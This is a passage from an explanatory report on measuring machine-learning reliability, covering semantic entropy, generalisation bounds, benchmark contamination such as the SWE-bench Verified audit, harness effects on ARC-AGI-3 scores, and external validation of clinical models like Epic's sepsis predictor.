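If the split works, epistemic uncertainty should detect the altered images better than aleatoric uncertainty. It clearly did for only four of seven methods with the ResNet and three of nine with a vision transformer. Deep ensembles and shallow ensembles (whose members share most of one network) were the only methods to succeed with both architectures, and they were also among the best on most of the other tests. Baur and colleagues recommend using ensembles where possible and treating the split with caution.

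The failures are harder to interpret because Baur and colleagues give motion artefacts as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, but also use motion blur as one of the changes meant to create epistemic uncertainty. Blur removes information, so a good aleatoric score should rise too. The same applies to many of the corrupted photographs in the earlier benchmark. Sharp X-rays showing a disease missing from the training data would be a fairer test of the epistemic score. The uncertain labels may also mix the two kinds of uncertainty, since a doctor may be unsure because the image is ambiguous or because she has rarely seen the disease.

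### Semantic entropy

Language models can express the same answer in many ways, so the spread of their outputs mixes doubt about the facts with variety in the wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a measure that ignores the wording:

1. Ask the model the same question several times (they used ten), with random variation in the choice of words.
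2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, use the share of answers in the group.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

One of their examples is the question of which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answered KRAS G12D. Suppose six of ten answers mean G12C and four mean G12D, all in different words. The semantic entropy is −0.6 × ln 0.6 − 0.4 × ln 0.4, or about 0.67. If each wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.3. If all ten answers meant G12C, the semantic entropy would fall to zero, while the entropy over wordings would still be 2.3.

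Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that doesn't group answers by meaning and 0.698 for P(True), the baseline closest to stated confidence. P(True) shows the model its own answer alongside alternatives and takes the probability the model gives to "True". On 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, semantic entropy also beat asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. But P(True) was slightly better when users rejected more than the most doubtful 20% of claims.

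The six models date from 2023, and P(True) improved with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller with current models. Stated confidence also takes much less compute, since the model generates one extra number instead of ten answers that must then be compared with each other.

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model makes consistently. If all ten answers are G12D, and that is wrong, the entropy is still zero. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. A model's stated confidence could in principle be low for a consistent error, but it may be high if the model has learned a false fact.

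The grouping can go wrong too. In one case, the method separated answers that gave a launch date as 1 October 1998 from those that gave it as 1998, and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. Later studies have changed the procedure, so published values of "semantic entropy" may not be comparable. *OpenHalDet* (2026) uses a different model to judge whether answers imply each other. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tests single claims and sorts 25 answers by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, so the entropy cannot exceed ln 3, or about 1.1.

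### How grading affects the comparison

To calculate an AUROC, testers must first decide which answers are wrong, and for free text they usually leave this to a grading program. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight uncertainty methods on four models and four datasets, using seven graders. The ranking of the methods changed with the grader.

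Length was one cause. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the grader is ROUGE-L (F1), which scores the overlap in words. The answer "Paris" gets 1. "The capital of France is Paris" gets only 0.29, because five of its six words are not in the reference, and a common threshold of 0.5 marks it wrong. An uncertainty method that multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer also gives long answers high uncertainty, because the product shrinks with every word. The method therefore appears to have detected an error, but both it and the grader have only responded to length.

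Santilli and colleagues confirmed this by using answer length as the uncertainty score. Length was competitive with real uncertainty methods when the grader compared words or overall similarity, but came last when a language model judged the answers. Semantic entropy may also be affected, because its standard version uses the same products of probabilities. Grading errors unrelated to the uncertainty method do less harm, since they pull every AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method.

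Four people also graded each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with them most closely. Santilli and colleagues recommend such judges, but only after testers have checked them against human grades on the same task. They also warn against using the same model to answer and to grade. If the model has wrongly learned that sotorasib targets G12D, it may give that answer with high confidence and then mark it correct.

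## Generalising from the training sample to new cases

Generalisation is about whether a model's answers are as good on new cases as on the training data, while calibration and error detection concern the confidence the model assigns to those answers. For now, "new cases" means new patients from the same population as the training patients, because testing at other hospitals raises further problems.

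### The generalisation gap

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, use the standard definition:

Generalisation gap = error rate on new cases − error rate on training cases

The detector gets 10% of the test X-rays and 2% of the training X-rays wrong, so the gap between its test and training error is 8 percentage points. An inaccurate detector can also have a small gap, since one that is right on 70% of both sets has a gap of zero. A change that raises training accuracy from 98% to 100% and test accuracy from 90% to 91% widens the gap to 9 points but improves the detector. A buyer therefore needs the test accuracy, while the gap is more useful to developers who want to know where the errors come from.

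The 2% is an exact count, but the 10% is an estimate of the error rate on future patients. The usual 95% margin comes from the normal approximation:

Margin = 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.019

Accuracy on new patients is therefore probably between 88.1% and 91.9%, and the gap between 6.1 and 9.9 points. The approximation works well for 1,000 cases at 90%, but it breaks down for small samples and extreme results. A model that got all of 50 test cases right would have a margin of zero. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any accuracy and any sample size:

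Margin = √(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 1,000)) = 0.043

Because this formula is more general, its margin is wider, at 4.3 points instead of 1.9. With 10,000 X-rays, the margins would be 1.4 and 0.6 points. Both formulas assume independent cases. If the 1,000 X-rays came from 250 patients with four images each, and the detector was either right on all four of a patient's images or wrong on all four, the normal margin would double.

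The formulas also assume that nobody used the test X-rays to choose the model. Suppose the developers train 100 versions, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and keep the one with the best test score. If the versions make their errors independently, its test score will average about 92%. Real versions share many errors, so the inflation is usually smaller. Hoeffding's inequality can cover all 100 versions at once if the developers fix them in advance. The 2 in the formula then becomes 2 × 100, which widens the margin to 6.4 points.

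If the developers instead look at each score before they build the next version, a count of 100 is too low, because they would have to include every version they might have built if the scores had come out differently. It is much simpler to choose the model on one set of X-rays and test it once on another.

### Indicators that need no test set

Some indicators use only the trained model and its training data. Researchers developed them partly to get guarantees without a test set and partly to explain why networks with far more weights than training cases often do well on new cases.

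Norm measures describe the size of the weights. Large weights may allow a network to fit individual training cases very closely, so a large norm should go with a large generalisation gap. The path norm combines the weights along every route from input to output. Sharpness measures describe how sensitive the training error is to changes in the weights. In one version, the tester finds the largest change that keeps the training error at 10% or less. A network that tolerates large changes doesn't depend on finely tuned weights, which may reflect details peculiar to the training data.

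A generalisation bound is a ceiling on the error rate that holds with a stated probability. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, start from a classic one:

R ≤ R̂ + Δ × √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)]

- R is the error rate on new cases, and R̂ is the error rate on the training cases.
- m is the number of training cases.
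- Δ is the range of the error on a single case, which is 1 if each answer is either right or wrong.
- δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails, for example 0.05.
- P is the probability that the researchers gave this model before they saw the training data.

The probabilities of all possible models add up to at most 1, so only a few models can have a large P. If the researchers divide a total probability of 1 equally among 100 versions, each has a P of 1/100, and the formula becomes the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality for 100 versions. In effect, the bound treats the training set as a test set that the developers have reused for every model training could have produced.

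Researchers usually give a higher P to models with a short description. If a model compresses to C bits, ln(1/P) is at most C × ln 2 + 2 × ln C. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a random choice among similar models instead of a single model, and replace ln(1/P) with a measure of how far the final probabilities are from the initial ones. These bounds are tighter for networks with low sharpness, because many networks with similar weights also fit the training data.

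Suppose the detector's developers trained it on 100,000 X-rays and can compress it to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. The penalty is then √(5,566 / 200,000), or 0.167, and the bound on the error rate is 18.7%. This bound is correct but nearly twice the 10% measured on the test set. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) calls a bound vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing. The detector's bound becomes vacuous at a compressed size of about 8.3 kilobytes. For a network of 20 megabytes, which is small by current standards, the bound would be 2,400%.

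### How well the measures track the gap

Even a vacuous bound could be a useful indicator if it were higher for networks with larger generalisation gaps. Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image classifiers. Their main analysis used 2,187 networks, covering every combination of seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, with three values each. They stopped training each network at about the same training loss, because otherwise the loss alone could have predicted the gap.

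They used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the networks' ranking by each measure with their ranking by gap. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.484 |
| Path norm | 0.373 |
| A PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 |
| Norm of all weights | 0.073 |
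| Number of weights | −0.175 |
| A bound based on spectral norms (how far each layer can stretch its input) | −0.537 |

A correlation of 0.484 means that the sharpness measure puts about 74% of pairs of networks in the right order. The spectral bound puts most pairs in the wrong order. The path norm's 0.373 is only slightly higher than the 0.362 that a measure would reach if it detected only a network's depth and otherwise guessed. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in a single setting and averaged the results over all seven settings. The depth-only measure fell to 0.11, while the path norm fell only to 0.311 and the sharpness measure rose to 0.516.

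Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to the averaging and argue that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst prediction. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, checking whether each measure changed in the same direction as the generalisation gap. Every measure was wrong 100% of the time for at least one change of settings, whereas random guessing would be wrong half the time. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but all had trouble predicting the effects of network width and depth.

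One reason is that a measure can change when the model's behaviour does not. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, which draws a straight boundary between two classes. Doubling all its weights doubles their norm but does not move the boundary, so every answer stays the same.

Harmless changes in training can have a similar effect. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing. Switching from one common optimiser to another cut the path norm from around 100,000 to around 0.1, and a lower learning rate brought the high values back, while the test error barely changed. Because all these settings are defensible, the path norm has poor repeatability. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was steadier but had a problem with validity, because it gave almost the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs,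 although the networks' error rates on them clearly differed.

Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training data. The bound was close to the actual error rates and ranked the three datasets correctly. But it does not depend on the training method, so it cannot help a developer choose between two methods.

Gastpar and colleagues prove that, if the network is flexible enough, no bound calculated only from the trained model and its training data can be close to the true error rate for every combination of data and training method. The same network and training set can occur both when the network is right on new cases and when it is wrong, and the bound has to be the same in both situations. If the training set is at most half the size of the largest set the networks could fit however it was labelled, no such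 bound can guarantee an estimate within less than about 12.5 percentage points of the true error rate.

This result may not apply to bounds that make extra assumptions about the data or the training method. Gastpar and colleagues recommend working on such bounds, but acknowledge that other researchers interpret the result differently. The result also doesn't apply to a held-out test, because the test uses new data.

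### Bounds for language models

Language models have billions of weights, but their training sets are also enormous, so the penalty can be moderate. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bound the log score for the next token. In a typical case, the score on the training text is about 2, and the bound allows it to worsen by 1.8, to 3.8, on newly drawn tokens. A score of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5% for the token that actually comes next, and 3.8 to about 2.2%. A model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give each a probability of 0.002%. The bound therefore guarantees performance far better than guessing, but still allows a sixfold drop in probability. The gaps researchers observe in practice are very small.

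A non-vacuous bound can still be only slightly better than random guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. When the sample used to calculate it was reduced from 200,000 to 32,000, the bound rose to 20.11 and became vacuous.

Many of these guarantees also do not apply exactly to the model in use. Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, but the bounds cover new continuations of passages in the training text, not new passages. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) notes that such bounds apply to compressed versions of the models, in this case with 2 bits per weight, and may not hold for the originals.

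The tightest recent result concerns fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model for a particular task. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model with 4 billion weights on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. Only the change from the base model counts towards the description length. They first trained a version with a large change, then transferred its skills to a compact version whose change took up about 15,000 times less space on average. The compact version kept 84% to 97% of the first version's accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the accuracy measured on the training problems, and 9 to 51 points above the base model's.

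A held-out test would still have given a better guarantee. Zhu and colleagues had between about 440,000 and 2.5 million training problems for each task. If they had held back 1,000 of them, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a margin of 4.3 points without any compression. Bounds from training data would be most useful when there are too few cases to hold any back, but they are also weakest with so few cases. With 1,000 training X-rays instead of 100,000, the penalty for the 1,000-byte detector would be 167 points.

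A true but loose bound is enough for some decisions. If a clinic can tolerate an error rate of 25%, a bound of 18.7% is sufficient. Bounds like this are not a reliable way to choose between two detectors, because one with a bound of 30% may make fewer errors than one with a bound of 18.7%. Their value is otherwise mainly scientific. A held-out test estimates the error rate more accurately but does not explain it. Finzi and colleagues, for example, show that their bound gets tighter as models grow, which may help to explain why larger language models generalise well.

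All these guarantees require that P does not depend on the training data. Zhu and colleagues' base model may already have been trained on some of the public mathematics problems, which would break this condition. The same difficulty arises in held-out tests of language models.

### Tests the model may have seen

Developers train language models on much of the public web, which contains many test questions and their answers. This overlap between training and test data is called contamination. If a model saw a question in training, it may have memorised the answer, so the result is closer to training accuracy than to test accuracy. The margins calculated above do not cover this error. For example, an accuracy of 81% on 500 questions has a normal margin of 3.4 points regardless of how many of the questions the model has seen.

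An overlap check searches the training data for long strings of words from the test. Suppose it finds matches for 200 of 1,000 questions, and the model answers 95% of these correctly but only 85% of the rest. The 85% is the safer estimate of performance on new questions. The 10-point difference may reflect easier questions as well as memorisation, because questions that many websites copy may also be easier. The check misses translations and paraphrases, and outsiders can rarely perform it because few developers publish their training data.

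Testers can instead change the names and numbers in old problems, or write new problems of the same kind. Suppose a model solves 90% of 500 old problems and 84% of 500 new ones. The drop of 6 points has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, so it is probably real but could be from 2 to 10 points. It is evidence of memorisation only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, which testers can check by giving both sets to people or to a model that cannot have seen either. With rewritten problems, a drop may also mean that the model is sensitive to wording, which is a robustness problem.

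A third approach tests a model only on problems published after its training data ends. Evaluators do not need access to the data, but they need a reliable end date, and developers may add newer material in later stages of training. A new problem can also closely resemble an old one. Because models have different end dates, a fair comparison can include only problems published after the latest one, and those problems become unsuitable for the next generation of models.

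### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults from 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to repair each fault, and automatic tests check the result. The faults, the original repairs and the benchmark are all public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of the benchmark and announced that the company would stop publishing scores on it.

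To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, using hints and varied prompts. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than the task's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the correct repairs and might have revealed them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

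The audit also found faulty scoring. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task did not specify, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI selected because o3 often failed them, but it amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model with no inside knowledge might therefore struggle to score more than about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The two problems interact, because a model that remembers the original repair can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its chain of thought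 included an option that the tests required but the task description left out, along with the software version that introduced it.

The audit shows that contamination occurred and probably raised scores, but not by how much for any model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It also notes that it significantly upgraded its scaffold, the software through which a model works on the tasks, in February 2026, so the same model may score differently before and after the upgrade.

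### One model, two harnesses

Such software can have a very large effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two sets of scores, published on the same day, for the same model on the same semi-private games.

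The difference was in the harness, the program that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for Astra.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
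| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores are 62.7% and 99.9%, but they come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the difference ranges from about 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

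Both figures can be valid, for different claims. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. A customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's own features learns more from the Provider Adapter score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. This is still a large improvement, but it does not show how well Sol would have done with an adapter.

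Even the higher score supports only a limited claim about generalisation. The games are new to the model, but they share a narrow format with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize points out that they do not represent the complexity of the real world.

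## Generalising to other places, groups and times

A hospital that buys the pneumonia detector will use it on its own patients, not on those whose X-rays the developers collected. External validation tests a model on data from an institution that contributed nothing to training. The qualifier "external" matters because, as Marconi and Cabitza (2025) point out in *Show and tell*, machine-learning developers also use "validation" to mean tuning a model on part of their own data.

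Suppose a second hospital tests the detector on 1,000 of its X-rays:

| | X-rays | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scanner | 700 | 630 | 90% |
| Second scanner | 300 | 190 | 63% |
| All | 1,000 | 820 | 82% |

Accuracy is 8 percentage points lower than at the original site, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. The entire drop comes from the second scanner. If the hospital later took half its X-rays on that scanner, average accuracy would fall to about 77% even if the detector did not change.

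Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, here 63%, and it depends on how the tester defines the groups. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as a combination of the right answer and an attribute that has no causal connection to it, so two diagnoses and two scanners give four groups. If the model correctly classifies 60 of the second scanner's 150 X-rays of patients with pneumonia and 130 of its 150 X-rays of patients without it, worst-group accuracy across these four groups is 40%.

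Very small groups make the worst-group accuracy too low. If a detector were 90% accurate in each of ten groups and the tester had 30 X-rays from each, the lowest of the ten results would average about 81% by chance alone.

The tester also has to know which groups matter. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, tries to find the affected cases without group labels. The method alters each training image in a fixed way and checks whether the trained model changes its answer, since cases that don't fit the model's shortcut tend to be more fragile. It was tested on Waterbirds, where a bird's background is a misleading clue to its type. Giving the fragile cases more weight in training raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true group labels were used.

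### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital software, offers a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients who develop sepsis above those who don't, of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

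Besides testing the model at a new hospital, the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Epic's figure was evidence that the model could identify patients whom clinicians were about to treat anyway, but hospitals need help finding patients whom clinicians would otherwise miss.

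Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) have since pooled the external tests of several Epic models in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

| Model | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled external AUROC | Lowest and highest external result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
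| Readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |

The deterioration model's performance held up on average, although it too varied a lot between sites. Some of the lowest results come from unusual patient groups. For example, the 0.63 for deterioration is from 500 people with COVID-19, and the 0.51 for readmission is from 467 people receiving antibiotics outside hospital.

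In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It beat the first version at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But every site had fine-tuned it on local patients beforehand, so the study can't show how well it works at a hospital that installs it unchanged.

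Three details in the study affect how a buyer should read these AUROCs:

- The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or drown in alerts, even if the AUROC was the same at both.
- The main figures count each visit once. Counting every prediction separately, over the whole stay, lowers the AUROC at Michigan from 0.82 to 0.72.
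- The study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable then. At Michigan, they made up 30% of the sepsis cases.

Using the model can also affect later measurements of its accuracy. Its alerts may lead doctors to order more antibiotics and blood cultures, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. The model could then appear more accurate because its alerts changed the labels. Wong, Currey and colleagues think this probably had little effect, since the rate of sepsis stayed the same and the hospitals had already used alerts from the first version.

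### How often and how far performance falls

Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, reviewed 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 (14.7%) included external validation. In an analysis that gave extreme results little weight, the AUROC was on average 0.037 lower at the new hospitals. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the validated studies and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. Individual changes ranged from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140.

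These figures cover only the models that researchers chose to test elsewhere. Of the validated studies, 83% used one or both of the same two public US datasets. A model developed on one of these datasets may perform better on the other than it would at a hospital in another country.

Marconi and Cabitza found external validation in an even smaller share (3.7%) of machine-learning articles in leading medical informatics journals. They counted articles that mentioned it in the title, abstract or keywords, so they will have missed some. Their count also includes articles that don't present a model for clinical use.

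*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that all six medical imaging models it reviewed did worse on independent data. The largest drops were often in specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly identified as healthy. One model, a fracture detector trained on younger patients, lost much of its specificity on older ones. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a larger review of deep learning in which performance fell by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 in almost a quarter of the studies.

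Models generalise better with some kinds of data than with others. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* lists a model based on brain scans that kept its accuracy at a hospital in India (96.4% where it was developed and 98.2% in India), while the AUROC of a model based on speech fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on other recordings. Models based on movement and handwriting fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% when tested on people who spoke a language missing from the training data.

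So the second hospital's loss of 8 points is not unusual, but none of these averages would have predicted it.

### Accuracy on the line

Researchers comparing many models need to test them all on the same change of place or time. WILDS contains ten datasets with such changes from real use, including satellite images and tissue samples. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that even methods that excel on artificial tasks still show large performance losses on WILDS. It also describes DomainBed, an earlier comparison of 14 training methods, which found that much of the progress claimed until then came from inconsistent testing.

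Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on ordinary test data. For many kinds of change in the data, the points lay close to a straight line, whatever the type of model, its settings or the amount of training data. The models were less accurate on the new data, but their ordinary test accuracy predicted how much less. R² in the table is the share of the variation in accuracy on new data that the line explains.

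| Training data | New data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A second test set collected in the same way | 0.997 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | Photographs from other cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from other cameras | 0.536 |
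| CIFAR-10 photographs | Added noise with the same patterns as the photographs | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Added noise that is independent in every pixel | 0.44 |
| Breast tissue from several hospitals | Tissue from a new hospital | No clear line |

The lines are straight only after a conversion called the probit, written Φ⁻¹, which turns a share into a position on the bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0 and one of 90% becomes 1.28. Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple case with two classes, each a round cloud of points in a space with very many dimensions. At the new place, the distance between the clouds changes by a factor α and their spread by a factor γ, and the clouds also move in a random direction. With so many dimensions, a random direction almost never coincides with the one the model uses to separate the classes, so the move hardly matters:

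Φ⁻¹(accuracy at the new place) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy at home)

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model that is 90% accurate at the original place would score 0.7 × 1.28 = 0.90 on the probit scale at the new place, which is about 82% accuracy. A model that is 95% accurate at the original place would fall to about 87%.

Effective robustness measures how far a model is above or below such a line. Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced it because a model may do better on new data simply because it is better everywhere. They pair it with relative robustness, which measures whether a change to the model actually helps:

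Effective robustness = accuracy at the new place − accuracy the line predicts from accuracy at home

Relative robustness = accuracy at the new place with the change − accuracy there without it

If the line above applied to the second hospital, the detector's effective robustness would be close to zero. Suppose its developers then train it differently, so that its accuracy is 86% at home and 80% at the second hospital. The line predicts 77.5% at the second hospital for a model with 86% at home, so effective robustness is now 2.5 points. But relative robustness is −2 points, because the old version got 82% right at the second hospital. Of the 204 models compared, none had both large effective robustness and large relative robustness.

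The line is most useful for choosing among models, since the model that performs best in the original setting will usually perform best elsewhere too. It can't replace a test at the new hospital, because finding the line requires testing several models there. The medical dataset in the comparison had no such line. Among models with 95% accuracy on tissue from the original hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

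### Equal scores, different models

That spread is an example of underspecification, the subject of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). The training data and the test score leave open which of several rules a model has learned. One detector might recognise shadows on the lung, while another partly relies on the home hospital's stamp. Both can be right on 900 of the 1,000 home X-rays, but only the first will do well on X-rays without the stamp.

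Testers can look for the problem by training the same model several times with different random starting points. If ten copies all score about 90% at the original hospital but between 74% and 88% at the second, with an average of 82%, the one copy a buyer receives may perform well above or below that average. Testing each copy's accuracy there requires labelled X-rays, but testers can measure how often the copies disagree without labels. Two copies that each make 100 errors on the same 1,000 X-rays can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 200 of them. Frequent disagreement shows that the copies did not all learn the same rule, but agreement is weaker evidence because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

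On the tissue samples, Miller and colleagues found that strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) considerably reduced the spread at the new hospital but did not remove it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the relationship between accuracy at the two places more linear.

### Distances between datasets

It would be convenient to measure how different the second hospital's X-rays are and calculate the loss from that. The classic theory has this form:

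|accuracy at home − accuracy at the new place| ≤ distance between the two distributions

One such distance is total variation, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. Suppose the second hospital prints a small logo on every X-ray and the first never does. The probability that an X-ray has a logo is then 0 at the first hospital and 1 at the second, so the total variation is 1, its maximum. The formula then sets no limit on how much performance a detector could lose at the second hospital, even though a detector that ignores the logo would lose none.

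Other distances are easier to calculate from samples. The Fréchet distance compares the averages and spreads of the numbers that a network computes from each image. Maximum mean discrepancy compares how similar images are within each dataset and between the two. A third approach trains a classifier to tell the datasets apart and measures how well it succeeds. For a single number, the squared Fréchet distance is

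(difference of the averages)² + (difference of the standard deviations)²

If average brightness is 0.5 at home and 0.6 at the second hospital, with the same standard deviation, the distance is 0.01. It would also be 0.01 if the second hospital's average were 0.4, but the detector might cope with bright images and fail on dark ones. The loss depends on the model as well as the two sets of images, and the distance doesn't take the model into account. Distances between images also don't measure changes in the labels. If the second hospital diagnosed pneumonia by stricter criteria, the detector's accuracy could fall with no change in the images.

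A hospital can still use distances between datasets to detect that its images have changed. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) used several of these distances in a regression to predict accuracy and found that the model's confidence already contained much of the information needed.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest estimate based on confidence takes the model's average confidence at the new place as its accuracy. At the second hospital, the detector's average confidence is 0.93, so this would predict 93%. But the detector was already overconfident at home, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 90%. The difference-of-confidences estimate allows for this:

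Estimated accuracy = accuracy at home − (average confidence at home − average confidence at the new place)

For the detector, the estimated accuracy is 0.90 − (0.95 − 0.93) = 0.88, or 88%, which is 6 points above the true 82%. The estimate would be correct if the detector were equally overconfident at both hospitals, but it is overconfident by 5 points at home and 11 at the second hospital.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a confidence threshold, set so that the share of home cases above it equals the accuracy at home. The share of new cases above the threshold is the estimated accuracy on those cases. Suppose a detector with more finely graded confidence values is 90% accurate at home, and 90% of its home answers have confidence above 0.87. If 84% of its answers at the second hospital are above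 0.87, its estimated accuracy there is 84%. In the paper's experiments, this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

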